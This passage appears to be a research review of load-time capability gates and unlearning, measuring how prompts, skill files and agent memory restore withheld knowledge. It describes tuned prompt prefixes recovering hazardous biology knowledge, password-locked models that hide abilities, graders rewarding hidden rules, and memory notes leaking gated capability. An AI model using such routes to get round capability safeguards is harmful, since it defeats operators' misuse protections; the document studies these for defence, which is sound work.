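$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid q, c)\;\big\|\;p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid q, c)\big)$$

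KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The rest of the objective still penalizes the model for giving the answer when $c$ is absent.

The repair worked almost completely. With RMU on Gemma, the score with the fact in the prompt rose from 0.00 to 0.99, while the score without it rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. In a case study of one question, the repaired model also answered correctly when the prompt paraphrased the fact and when the model had to assemble an author's full name from three clues. Scores fell when the researchers buried the fact in long paragraphs or mixed it with contradictory statements, but remained well above those of the unrepaired models.

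The loss is a fault for the uses the researchers intend, such as erasing copyrighted books and personal records, because a user who pastes in her own record still expects the model to read it. But an operator who removes virology knowledge to prevent misuse may see the same loss as protection. The training objective does not distinguish between a personal record and a laboratory protocol.

The experiments also show that an operator can suppress a model's recall of a fact with or without suppressing its ability to use that fact when it appears in a prompt. A host that wanted to give trusted users a restricted database would need the repaired kind of model, at least for those users.

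However, the protection is open to doubt. An unlearned model might fail on harmless text close to the forbidden subject, and its weights might still contain the hazardous knowledge even though it fails on hazardous text.

### Examples that bring back hidden knowledge

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, looked for both problems. They applied five unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, using the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. To check for damage to related knowledge, they had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless expert-level questions on each subject.

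RMU lowered Zephyr's score by about one point on MMLU but by 51 points on the harmless biology questions, from 98% to 47%. An operator who relied on MMLU would have concluded that the method had almost no side effects. Only language models checked the biology questions, so some may be flawed, but the original model's near-perfect score suggests that few are.

Diamant and colleagues then placed solved questions before each hazardous biology question. The solved questions came from the hazardous test itself, the harmless expert set, or the school and college biology parts of MMLU. The table gives the percentage of hazardous questions answered correctly. The ELM method trains a model to avoid words it associates with expertise in the subject.

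| Solved examples in the prompt | Zephyr, original | Zephyr after ELM | Llama after ELM | Zephyr after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 26.6 | 33.2 | 31.7 |
| Hazardous biology | 65.0 | 39.7 | 29.6 | 24.9 |
| Harmless expert biology | 64.2 | 47.1 | 34.3 | 24.4 |
| School and college biology | 63.6 | 55.8 | 39.1 | 28.6 |

Putting school and college biology examples in the prompt restored about three-quarters of what ELM had removed from Zephyr. The examples did not contain the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Oddly, the examples furthest from the hazardous subject helped most. This may be because they show the model competent answers without the kind of text that ELM taught it to avoid.

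Only ELM's scores changed with the number of examples, generally rising as Diamant and colleagues added more solved questions, then dipping slightly at the highest counts. They also tried paragraphs of different lengths from the forbidden material, harmless training text and Wikipedia. They plot those results but don't discuss them.

With the other four methods, solved examples usually lowered scores to about 25%, which is chance. The models were probably choosing the same letter every time, since different methods often ended on exactly the same score and many scored exactly 25% on the harmless questions. If so, these scores are not evidence of what the models know, or of whether the knowledge was removed.

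One result confirms that knowledge could survive removal. After a removal method called OrthoGrad, Llama scored 27.4% on hazardous biology, and adding ordinary examples to the prompt lowered the score to about 25%. A prompt prefix tuned by an optimisation program with access to the weights raised it to 62.5%, not far below the original model's 69.1%.

When a prompt raises an unlearned model's score, it may have supplied the missing knowledge or brought back knowledge the model still had. If a module is actually absent, the prompt can make up for it only by supplying the knowledge, so results from unlearned models may overstate how much solved examples can help a model get around a gate.

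### How far a filtered model is from the missing skill

A model that never trained on a skill may still be close to having it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without scoring their predictions for positions in which the king was in check. A player in check must get out of it immediately. The models put about half their probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

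But the models had learned most of the rest. Among the legal replies, the model ranked the move from the actual game highest in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. Replies to check had still appeared in the models' input as part of longer games, so Marosi and Antal also trained some models on games without any checks. These models ranked legal replies nearly as well.

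When training on check positions resumed, the models reached the target level with less than 0.8% of the data that a new model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% if some preparatory steps without check training are counted. An equally difficult rule with scrambled move labels took 2.4 to 16 times as much data, so the models were benefiting from what they already knew about chess. Marosi and Antal found the same pattern for the programming language Rust, which they had largely filtered out of a 7-billion-parameter model's training text.

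They also found that a low score is a poor indicator of how much a model is missing. They compared pairs of training runs that started near the lowest possible score and tried to predict which would regain the skill with less data. Predictions based on the starting scores were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while a measure based on how well a fully trained model did at the same stage of general progress was right 85% of the time.

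A denied model's score can mislead anyone who uses it to judge a gate. Two denied models could both score at chance even if one needs only a small correction to recover and the other needs to learn a whole subject. However, all of these experiments returned the missing data through training. A chess model that reads only moves can't follow a written explanation of check, and we can only guess whether a short explanation would have the same effect on a language model as that training.

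### Reading an answer and having a capability

The open-book exam in *Deep Ignorance* was deliberately easy enough that a person with no training in biology could pass it by reading the abstract. A model that passes it therefore gives its user nothing that the abstract did not already contain. Passing shows that filtering leaves reading comprehension intact, which is necessary but far from sufficient for restoring a capability through the prompt.

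Suppose an abstract reports that a certain sugar keeps a vaccine stable at room temperature. An open-book question might be which sugar it was. Someone developing a stable vaccine has to choose among several additives, plan the tests, and work out why a batch failed. The abstract covers almost none of this. To help, a model would have to combine many papers, apply them to a case that none of them describes, and correct its mistakes along the way.

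There is little evidence on these harder steps. Assembling an author's name from three clues goes slightly beyond copying, but only one question tested this. In *CL-bench*, models had to complete whole tasks using unfamiliar material, and they solved fewer than a fifth on average. Context therefore probably restores a much smaller share of a capability for whole tasks than for questions about a passage.

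The exam could instead understate the risk, for two reasons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so a current frontier model would make better use of the same text. The exam also supplied abstracts, whereas a real user could attach full papers with methods sections.

The closed-book score has a similar weakness. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge related to biological risk, and the researchers trained their unfiltered model only until it answered half of the original questions correctly. That model had not shown that it could do hazardous work either. A filter or gate might withhold much more or much less of the practical ability than of the factual knowledge.

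### What carries over to a load-time gate

A limited search found no study designed to test a model with a module switched off, or an adapter withheld, while giving it rich context on the missing subject. The closest is the Kalamang translation experiment with and without an adapter, but it covered a single low-resource language rather than a large body of knowledge.

Filtered models are a reasonable substitute for models with a GRAM module removed, since Roland and colleagues found that the two predict text about equally well. But they could differ in how they read a passage, for reasons that pull in opposite directions:

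- GRAM's shared weights learn from some of the virology text, so a denied model has already had some practice with virology terms. This could help it use a virology paper.
- The virology module is on during that training, so the shared layers get almost no practice at processing virology text without it. This could make a denied model worse at reading the paper.

Researchers could settle this with little effort by running the open-book exam on a single GRAM model with the virology module on and then off, each time with and without the abstracts.

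Unlearned models are a poor substitute for denied models in these experiments. RMU and circuit breaking train a model to mishandle text on a subject, which stops it from using a passage about that subject. Switching off a module involves no such training, so a denied model will probably read supplied text about as well as a filtered one. A gate that includes a round of unlearning, like the one Jin and colleagues built, might block some of this reading, but it might also damage related harmless knowledge.

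Circuit breaking could also be part of a load-time gate, because it consists of adapters. For a denied user, an operator could switch off the virology module and attach the circuit-breaking adapters, so that the model would lack the knowledge and be less able to use it if the prompt supplied it. For a trusted user, the operator would load the module and leave the adapters off. This would work only on hosted models, and it would have the drawback of stopping an unverified student from getting help with a published virology paper.

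## Measuring how much capability a given context adds

To measure how much capability a gate still withholds, a researcher needs one model with a removable module. She would test the model with the module off and on, both with and without a helpful context in the prompt. Much of the dispute over load-time gates is about how the four scores would compare.

### Four scores and what to calculate from them

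Let $D$ and $A$ be the scores of the denied and the allowed model when the prompt contains only the task, and let $D_c$ and $A_c$ be their scores when it also contains a given context. Four quantities are then useful:

$$\text{gate effect} = A - D \qquad\qquad \text{context uplift} = D_c - D$$

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{D_c - D}{A - D} \qquad\qquad \text{remaining gate effect} = A_c - D_c$$

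None of them is an established measure, but they are only differences and one ratio. Here they are for some invented scores on a set of virology tasks, with a textbook chapter as the context:

| | No context | With the chapter | Gain from the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied model | 30 | 58 | 28 |
| Allowed model | 70 | 76 | 6 |
| Allowed minus denied | 40 | 18 | |

The gate effect is 40 points and the context uplift is 28, so the recovery fraction is 28/40, or 0.7. The gate still withholds 18 points, rather than 12 (40 − 28), because an allowed user can paste in the same chapter and gain 6 points from it.

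The recovery fraction compares a denied user who has the chapter with an allowed user who does not. This comparison matters if the operator wants to keep denied users below the level that the module alone provides. The remaining gate effect compares two users who both have the chapter, so it measures how much the module still adds when everyone has good documents. The two measures can support opposite conclusions. If the chapter had also lifted the allowed model by 28 points, to 98, the recovery fraction would still be 0.7, but the remaining gate effect would be the full 40 points.

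Something like this happened in the Kalamang experiment. For translation into Kalamang, the sentence pairs with glosses had a recovery fraction of about 1.1, but the adapter added 8.5 points even when both prompts contained those pairs.

The fraction is also unreliable when the gate effect is small. In Huang and Singh's sealed test, the private experts lowered the score by 0.6 points, and dividing by such an effect gives a meaningless result. Like GRAM's compute ratio, the fraction also doesn't show how capable the denied model is in absolute terms, so it is best to publish all four scores, not only the ratio.

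Studies of skill packages often report a different ratio, the normalised gain, which is the uplift divided by the distance to a perfect score. Here it is 28/70, or 0.4. It contains no information about a gate, so it can't replace the recovery fraction.

### How to run the comparison

A fair test of a gate would go roughly as follows:

1. Give the same tasks to all four arms, with the same agent software, time limits and grader.
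2. Add a control for each state of the gate, with irrelevant text as long as the helpful context.
3. Use held-out tasks, which played no part in training the module or writing the context.
4. Check that the context does not contain the answers.
5. Run every task several times in every arm.
6. Search for the context that helps the denied model most, and do the searching on other tasks than the final ones.

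*SkillBuffBench* (2026) varies the skills and memory available to an agent, testing every combination three times. It compares runs only if they share the same task, model and agent software. It has only four tasks, but the same design would suit a load-time capability gate if the module were varied instead of the memory.

The controls are needed because a long text on any subject can change a score. It might distract the model or prompt a fuller answer. If irrelevant text of the same length raises the denied model's score from 30 to 34, then only 24 of the 28 points come from the chapter's content. An attacker benefits from all 28 points, but only those 24 are evidence that the chapter restored withheld knowledge.

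Testing on held-out tasks shows whether a context helps beyond the tasks it was built from. *EconSkills* (2026) gave web agents skills extracted from earlier tasks, then tested them on 100 new variants. The success rate rose from 41.0% to 49.3%. In 300 matched pairs of runs, the skills turned 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures, an imbalance that would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The overall success rates alone would not show those 21 new failures.

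Overlap between the test and the training data would inflate the gate effect, just as answers in the prompt inflate the uplift. Huang and Singh dropped any test candidate whose prompt or tool names were at least 85% similar to a training example. The equivalent check for the context is to search it for the expected outputs. If it contains them, the test measures reading, as the open-book biology exam was designed to do.

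### The largest paired test of added context

SkillsBench covers two of the four cells, with and without context. Li and colleagues ran each task three times with skills and three times without, in every combination of model and agent software, for a total of 9,396 runs. Skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, which is the equivalent of a context uplift for models with nothing switched off.

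To keep answers out of the skills, skill writers had to work independently of the benchmark, and an automated check rejected any skill that contained a task's filenames, constants, commands or expected outputs. One task is to analyze hedge funds' regulatory filings. No model passed it without a skill, but 68.5% of runs succeeded with one that explained where the filings are, how they are laid out and how to compare quarters.

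All 18 combinations improved, but the gain ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. The gain measured on one model is therefore a poor predictor of the gain on another. Gains also differed by subject, from 9.7 points in mathematics to 28.8 in natural science.

The 18.9-point rise in cybersecurity, the subject closest to a dual-use gate, is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only seven tasks. An intrusion detection task gained 81.5 points and a task on auditing software dependencies gained 59.3. The other five lost between one and two points on average, so those two tasks account for the entire rise. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) re-analysed 180 runs of an agent in hacking competitions and found a gain of 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to +24.6. That interval includes both zero and the SkillsBench figure, so the experiment was too small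 to rule out either. The paper suggests that skills help less when the environment already gives the agent detailed feedback on its mistakes. This is plausible for hacking, where the agent can try things and read the error messages.

Results for ordinary programming are also mixed. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, skills produced limited gains in software repositories and some losses where the skill conflicted with the rest of the project.

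Li and colleagues chose their skills from the best available. On a quality scale from 0 to 12, the skills in the benchmark average 10.1, while publicly available ones average 6.2. A casual user would probably gain less than the benchmark shows, though a determined user would look for the good ones.

### Skills as a way around an access tier

Weaker models with skills sometimes matched stronger models without them. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of the time with skills, slightly more than GLM 5.1 did without them (32.7%). This suggests that if an operator reserves its strongest model for vetted customers, other customers can get similar results by attaching the right files to a weaker model.

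The published scores allow a check on this, because several developers have both a weaker and a stronger model in the benchmark. Treating the weaker one as "deny" and the stronger one as "allow" gives all four cells. The table does so for four pairs, all run in the same agent software, OpenHands:

| Weaker model / stronger model | Gap without skills | Weaker model's uplift | Recovery fraction | Gap with skills for both |
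|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Opus 4.8 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 / M3 | 11.6 | 16.8 | 1.4 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini / GPT-5.5 | 21.6 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite / 3.1 Pro | 17.8 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 32.7 |

In the first two pairs, skills improved the weaker model by more than the original gap between the two models. But when both models had skills, the gap narrowed only for the Claude pair. It grew in the other three because the stronger model made better use of the same files.

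Results may differ for a load-time gate, because the weaker and stronger models in these pairs differ in general ability, including the ability to follow a long document. A model denied one module should read a skill document about as well as a model allowed that module, and it has more to learn from the document. The document would therefore probably narrow the gap more often when a model lacks a single subject than when it is weaker overall, but nobody has measured this.

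### Some of the gain came from knowing how the grader worked

In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) compared the instructions, graders and skills of SkillsBench line by line. In three tasks, the grader enforced a rule that the skill explained but the instructions left out.

One task asks for the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its reference answer, 3,878 km. That answer was calculated using a map projection specified in the skill but not in the instructions. When Zhang and Long submitted the great-circle distance for the same earthquake, 3,553 km, the grader rejected it. Li and colleagues had attributed an agent's answer of 3,562 km to a wrong boundary coordinate, but the agent may have used the great-circle method, which is a sensible choice.

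Another task asks for formulas in a spreadsheet, but the grader reads only their stored results. Zhang and Long submitted two workbooks with the same 143 formulas. The one without stored results passed three of the six tests, and the one with them passed all six. The last of the three tasks never defines a flood, but the skill does. The evidence for this task comes from reading the code, not from testing the grader.

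Skills raised scores on these three tasks by 74.6 points on average. Excluding them lowered the mean gain from 18.7 points to 16.1 in the runs that Zhang and Long analysed, so most of the benefit of skills remains. (The 18.7 figure is higher than 16.6 because they used a somewhat different set of runs and weighted them differently.) The audit did not cover everything, and Zhang and Long name the intrusion-detection task, which has the largest gain in cybersecurity, as one that still needs checking.

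The same fault could seriously distort the results of a gate test. Suppose a grader accepts virology answers only in a certain notation, which both the module's training papers and the textbook chapter happen to use. A denied model that knows the answer but writes it differently would fail. The researcher would see a large gate effect and a recovery fraction near 1, even though the module and the chapter had mainly supplied the notation. To avoid this, the researcher should state every grading rule in the instructions for every arm.

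The no-context arm must also exclude any context that the agent software adds by default. OpenHands comes with 48 skills of its own, and they appeared in four of the six "no-skill" prompts that the benchmark's maintainers examined. Researchers can catch this by saving the complete prompt of every run.

### Telling an effect from luck

Performance was worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench. Zhang and Long tested whether such losses were real. For each task and configuration, they shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" among the runs to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Of the 83 tasks they could test, 26 had a significant gain and none had a significant loss.

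This does not rule out harm from skills. Zhang and Long estimate that, with three runs per condition in 18 configurations, a skill would have to lower a task's score by about 24 points for the test to be likely to detect it. Ten runs per condition would reduce that threshold to about 13 points.

An operator with a single gated model has far less data per task. If the model passes a task about half the time and each arm gets three runs, the difference between the arms has a standard error of about 41 points, so the result for any one task is very weak evidence. Averaging over 87 such tasks cuts the standard error to about 4 points, which is enough to detect an uplift of 28 points but not to distinguish a recovery fraction of 0.6 from one of 0.7.

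### A gain from text with no domain content

Huang and Singh's experiment contains a small example of how a context uplift can appear from nothing. Besides testing the private experts, they tested the original model with a prompt that stated an authorisation and taught it nothing about using tools. On the 75 tasks of the independent tool-use benchmark, the results were:

| Version | Tasks passed | Pass rate |
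|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38 | 50.7% |
| Original model with the authorisation text | 41 | 54.7% |
| Private experts allowed | 54 | 72.0% |

The text contained none of the missing skill, yet with it in context the model solved three of the 16 tasks that the gate withholds. A naive reading would count this as recovering about a fifth of the gate effect. Either the extra text changed the model's behaviour in some general way, or the model solved the three tasks by luck.

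Luck is the more likely explanation, because the denied model also passed 41 tasks, with no authorisation text and no private expert running. The text therefore produced no gain over the denied run. The denied model should have behaved exactly like the original, but Huang and Singh generated the two models' answers in separate batches, and small numerical differences can change what a model writes. The wording differed on 99 of the benchmark's 100 cases.

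A significance test would have given the same warning. For paired results, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks that both versions pass or both fail. If a context turns $b$ failures into successes and $c$ successes into failures, the probability of at least $b$ gains by chance is

$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\, 2^{-(b+c)}$$

A net gain of three tasks is the strongest evidence when there are three gains and no losses, but even then $p$ is $1/8$, so this result could not have been significant. The private experts gained 16 tasks and lost none, for which $p$ is about 1 in 65,000.

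Both safeguards are necessary because they catch different errors. The test would have shown that three tasks are too few to interpret. With 7,500 tasks, a gain of four points would probably have passed the test, and only a control with irrelevant text could show that the content did not cause the gain.

### Why a clean measurement is still a lower bound

Once a researcher has dealt with leaked answers, hidden grading rules and luck, the uplift she is left with is probably too low. She has tried a few contexts, and an attacker is free to use the best one that exists:

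$$\max_{c}\,(D_c - D) \;\ge\; D_{c'} - D \quad \text{for every context } c' \text{ that she tried}$$

In *SkillsInjector*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the measured gain depends heavily on how the context is supplied. They gave fixed models the same libraries of skills in different ways and averaged the success rates over five sets of tasks. The average was 40.2% without skills, 42.6% with one skill picked at random, and 24.8% with the whole library at once. It rose to 58.7% when a small trained program chose the skills for each task and adjusted their descriptions. A tester who tried only the whole library would have concluded that the skills do harm, although they added 18.5 points when chosen and described this way.

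The form of the material also matters. *EconSkills* also tried giving agents the raw record of a matching earlier run in place of a skill, and success fell from 41.0% to 7.0%, largely because the agents stopped too early.

No tester can try every option. The library released with *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 216,938 skills, including 9,160 drawn from papers in the journal *PLOS Pathogens*. The winner of a large search may also have been lucky. Suppose an agent completes a task 60% of the time and a tester tries 82 useless skills, five times each. The agent will succeed on all five runs with about six of them. The tester therefore has to score the winning context again on fresh runs. Zhang and Long found that picking whichever condition had scored better, with or without the skill, seemed to add 5.2 points over always loading the skill, but it scored 1.6 points lower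 on runs that weren't used to make the choice.

A password is an extreme example of a context that testers would miss. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a short password. A tester without the password could try thousands of sensible prompts and wrongly conclude that the models lack those abilities.

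A low score alone cannot show whether a denied model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't display it, like a password-locked model. Finetuning can help tell the two apart, as in the GRAM tests. In the password experiments, a few good demonstrations were often enough to unlock the abilities, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably, when the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the answers.

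An operator can run this check on its own denied model even if its users cannot finetune. If a few demonstrations from one narrow area of virology restore the model's knowledge of the rest of the subject, the shared weights probably contained that knowledge already, and an untried prompt may restore it too.

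## Agent memory and capability that builds up after loading

The tests described so far score a denied model with a fixed context. An agent with memory writes part of its own context and adds to it after each task, so an earlier score may no longer hold. The load-time gate decides once, at the start of a session. If the agent's notes improve, a denied model can become more capable for months while the gate's decisions stay the same.

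### How an agent turns its work into notes

Suppose a guest asks a hotel's booking agent to upgrade three rooms that were booked as a group. An agent with memory goes through a cycle:

1. Act. The agent charges the guest for each room separately, and the hotel's system rejects the result.
2. Record. The software keeps a log of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, known as a trace.
3. Condense. A language model reads the trace and writes a short lesson, such as "settle a group's total as one charge".
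4. Store. The software saves the lesson in a file or database that outlasts the session.
5. Retrieve. When a similar request arrives, a search finds the lesson and places it in the context.
6. Act again. The agent makes one charge, and the new trace goes back to step 2.

The weights stay the same throughout, and what the agent learned in one session reaches the next as ordinary text.

### Two memory systems and what they gained

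*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. Before a task, the system retrieves the lessons whose text best matches the request and adds them to the agent's instructions. Afterwards, a language model judges from the trace whether the agent succeeded, then extracts new lessons from both successes and failures. The memory starts empty, and nobody supplies correct answers.

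On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, giving agents a memory of lessons from past attempts raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 3.4. Lessons from failures also helped. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

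*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a system that keeps one long "playbook" of short entries. ACE divides the work among three roles. A Generator attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it. A Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a Curator turns them into new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so a model never rewrites the whole text.

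That last choice avoids a failure the researchers call context collapse. An older method had the model rewrite its whole memory after each task. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the model had shortened the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no memory. An operator who measured a denied agent only at step 61 would have badly underestimated how much its notes could help.

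On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector had the correct answers for the training tasks, and to 57.2% when it did not. The same model filled all three roles, so the improvement did not come from a stronger model. An agent that learned only from the test tasks, updating its playbook after each one, reached 56.1%.

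The more recent *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) improves both the notes and the procedure for writing them. When a weaker model used notes built with a stronger one, its method also lost 4–7% less performance than earlier methods did. This matters for gates because a model denied a module may be reading notes from a version of itself that had it.

None of these models had a module withheld, so the gains measure context uplift rather than recovery. The notes mostly record things an agent can find out by trying, such as how a website's search filter behaves. An agent without a virology module could not discover much virology this way. It might learn more about attacking a particular piece of software, because the feedback is immediate.

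### Skills mined from production traces

Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, tested whether a company could turn its agents' old traces into skills that help with new tasks. GPT-5.4 both did the tasks and wrote the skills. The tasks came from the benchmarks ThinkingBox-Bench (business support, such as insurance changes and hotel bookings) and APEX-Agents (investment banking, law and management consulting).

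The researchers varied the form of the skill and the evidence it was based on. The skill was either a workflow plan, which lists steps in order, or an ontology, which describes the things involved, their possible states and the rules that apply, and leaves the order to the agent. The evidence was either successful runs only, a mix of successes and failures labeled as such, or the same mix without labels. They divided the tasks into five groups and tested each skill only on the group that had supplied none of its evidence.

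The table gives the pass rate without a skill, then the change in percentage points with each kind of skill and its 95% interval.

| Skill form and evidence | ThinkingBox-Bench | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 48.9% | 26.6% |
| Workflow, successes only | +2.4 (0.2 to 4.5) | +1.1 (−0.3 to 2.5) |
| Workflow, labelled mix | +3.8 (1.5 to 6.1) | +0.4 (−1.0 to 1.8) |
| Workflow, unlabelled mix | +1.0 (−1.2 to 3.1) | +0.4 (−0.8 to 1.6) |
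| Ontology, successes only | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.5) | +1.6 (0.2 to 3.0) |
| Ontology, labelled mix | +2.9 (0.6 to 5.2) | +1.5 (0.1 to 3.0) |
| Ontology, unlabelled mix | −0.4 (−2.4 to 1.5) | +0.9 (−0.6 to 2.4) |

These gains are small, and five of the twelve intervals exclude zero. After Kang and colleagues corrected for testing six kinds of skill, none of the APEX-Agents gains was statistically significant. Some skills lowered scores in particular fields. For example, ontologies mined from successes reduced the hotel score by 4.4 points, with an interval from −8.7 to −0.4.

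Changes in the hosted model could also explain part of the differences, because many of the no-skill runs were older than the runs with skills. In a pilot on 24 consulting tasks, new no-skill runs passed 25.8% of the time, while earlier ones had passed 33.8%. That drop of 8 percentage points is larger than any average gain in the table.

On some tasks, one line of a skill can determine whether the agent succeeds. The example of the single charge for a group booking comes from this study. On two such tasks, the agent succeeded in all ten runs with ontologies that stated the rule and in none of the ten with ontologies that did not. A mined rule can also be wrong. One car insurance skill took a signed-form requirement from a case in another state and applied it everywhere, which caused all five runs of a task to fail.

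### Skills that agents wrote before trying the task

Li and colleagues found that agents did worse on SkillsBench with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. In a first session, the agent read the task and could inspect its files, but was told to write a reusable skill package without solving the task. A fresh session of the same agent then attempted the task with only that package. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 43.0% with no package to 34.9%, GPT-5.5 from 46.8% to 35.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.0% to 24.5%. The same agents gained 18 to 25 points from packages written by people.

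The researchers then read a small sample of the runs. Ten of the 12 GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs they checked never opened or mentioned the packages. An unopened package should not lower a model's score by 11 points, so much of the loss remains unexplained. With Claude, both sessions shared one trial, and on one task writing the package took up the whole run. In another case, the package gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres, without qualification, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading too. The clearest success was a package that was effectively an answer key, because its author could see the parts of the app that the grader would check.

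Feedback is probably the main reason these results differ from the gains from ACE, ReasoningBank and mined traces. The writers in SkillsBench worked before anyone had attempted the task and could only guess what would go wrong, whereas those in the other systems had a record of real attempts.

It is less clear how much the writer also needs labels showing which attempts succeeded. These labels raised scores by 3.1 points on ThinkingBox-Bench (1.4 to 4.7) but only 0.3 on APEX-Agents (−0.8 to 1.4). ReasoningBank worked although its judge was right only 72.7% of the time, and simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues found a case where poor feedback did harm. On a test of labelling financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it was given the correct answer after each question, but lowered it to 67.3% when it was not.

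The choice of skills also matters. In the *SkillsInjector* experiments, Li and colleagues distilled many of their skills from earlier runs and measured each one's effect. On one airline task, which the agent passed 60% of the time without help, adding a single skill changed the pass rate by between −20 and +40 percentage points, depending on the skill. One of the harmful skills shared the word "insurance" with the customer's request, so a search by wording would have ranked it highly. Across all the benchmarks, choosing skills by text similarity gave an average success rate of 48.5%, about 10 points below the team's own method, which predicts each skill's benefit.

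Model authorship alone does not explain the failures, since models also wrote the ACE playbooks and the mined skills. But a skill written by a human expert can contain knowledge the model never had. A model that writes a skill before attempting the task can use only what it already knows. A model denied a module lacks the relevant knowledge, so it is unlikely to rebuild the module by writing notes for itself. It might recover part of the capability if it can attempt gated tasks many times and see the results, or if the notes come from a person or model that has the missing knowledge, which could be the same model with the module switched on.

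### Notes that cross a permission boundary

Suppose a security company uses an agent with a gated cybersecurity module. On Monday, an authorised analyst asks it to find a flaw in a server program. The gate lets the module load, and the agent finds the flaw and saves a note on the method. On Tuesday, a contractor who isn't authorised to use the module asks the agent about a similar program. The gate blocks the module, but the memory search finds Monday's note, and the agent follows it.

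The gate worked correctly on both days. An engineer who counted calls to the module on Tuesday, as Huang and Singh did in their tests, would find none. Yet the contractor has the method that the module produced. The same thing can happen with a single user if the company withdraws the analyst's permission and the agent keeps its notes.

A note holds much less than the module, so one note restores only a small part of the capability. But if many authorised sessions write to a shared memory, it could gradually fill with the module's most useful output, already sorted by the tasks people ask about. The denied agent would then not need a user who can describe what is missing, because authorised agents would already have written it down.

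To prevent this, the software has to record the permissions under which each note was written. Existing designs already record much of this information. *MemLineage* (2026) stores who wrote an entry, which earlier entries it came from, a trust level, and fingerprints of its source and of the context at the time. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes recording the capability token, a credential that authorised the agent to write the entry. For a load-time gate, the record would also have to list which modules were on.

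Agents often summarise old notes into new ones, so the restriction has to pass from one to the next. Let $A(n)$ be the set of gated modules that were on when the agent wrote note $n$, and let $S(n)$ be the earlier notes it drew on. The permissions a reader needs are then

$$R(n) = A(n) \,\cup \bigcup_{s \in S(n)} R(s)$$

and a session with permissions $P$ may read the note only if $R(n) \subseteq P$. If the agent combines Monday's note with one from a virology session, a reader of the summary needs both permissions. *MAP-Graph* (2026) and *ClawMMU* (2026) apply equivalent rules to ordinary access rights, so that a derived note is readable only where all of its sources are.

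### What withholding the notes costs

A rule this strict withholds many harmless notes. In Monday's session, the agent may also have learned that the analyst prefers short reports, or that the company's test server restarts at noon. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a similar problem with a session that contains a user preference, a private email and a web excerpt. If the whole session gets the strictest label that applies to any part of it, most of the memory becomes unusable. AgentKernel therefore labels each item separately.

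Separate labels work less well for modules than for emails, because a module that is on can influence every word the model generates, whereas an email is a distinct piece of text. The software could safely leave what the analyst typed herself unrestricted, since the module had no part in it. But it would have to restrict everything the model wrote, including the note about the noon restart. In a model with a router, like FlexOlmo, the software could check whether the gated expert ran while the model was writing the note, but this would miss the expert's influence on earlier steps.

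A person could review notes and release the harmless ones. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) allows this for one item and one audience at a time, and the release does not cover later notes that draw on the item. This limits the effect of a mistaken release but requires staff who can recognise a dangerous note. Without such releases, an unauthorised agent starts with less in memory and repeats errors that an authorised one has already corrected.

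### When to check permission again

The most direct approach is to check every time the agent reads its memory. Liu built and tested a version of this for agents that talk to several people. Each memory item has a label listing who was present when the agent recorded it. Before every call to the model, the software admits only items that everyone now present may see. If it cannot determine who is present, it admits only public items.

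The system built 200,000 contexts from 10,000 synthetic conversation histories, and none contained a forbidden item. Ordinary retrieval, which ignored the labels, included forbidden items in 82% of contexts. The restriction also improved the search for permitted items, because forbidden ones no longer took up places in the results. The guarantee holds only if the software identifies people correctly and checks every route from memory to model. Liu did not test gated modules, but the same check could compare the modules a note requires with the session's permissions.

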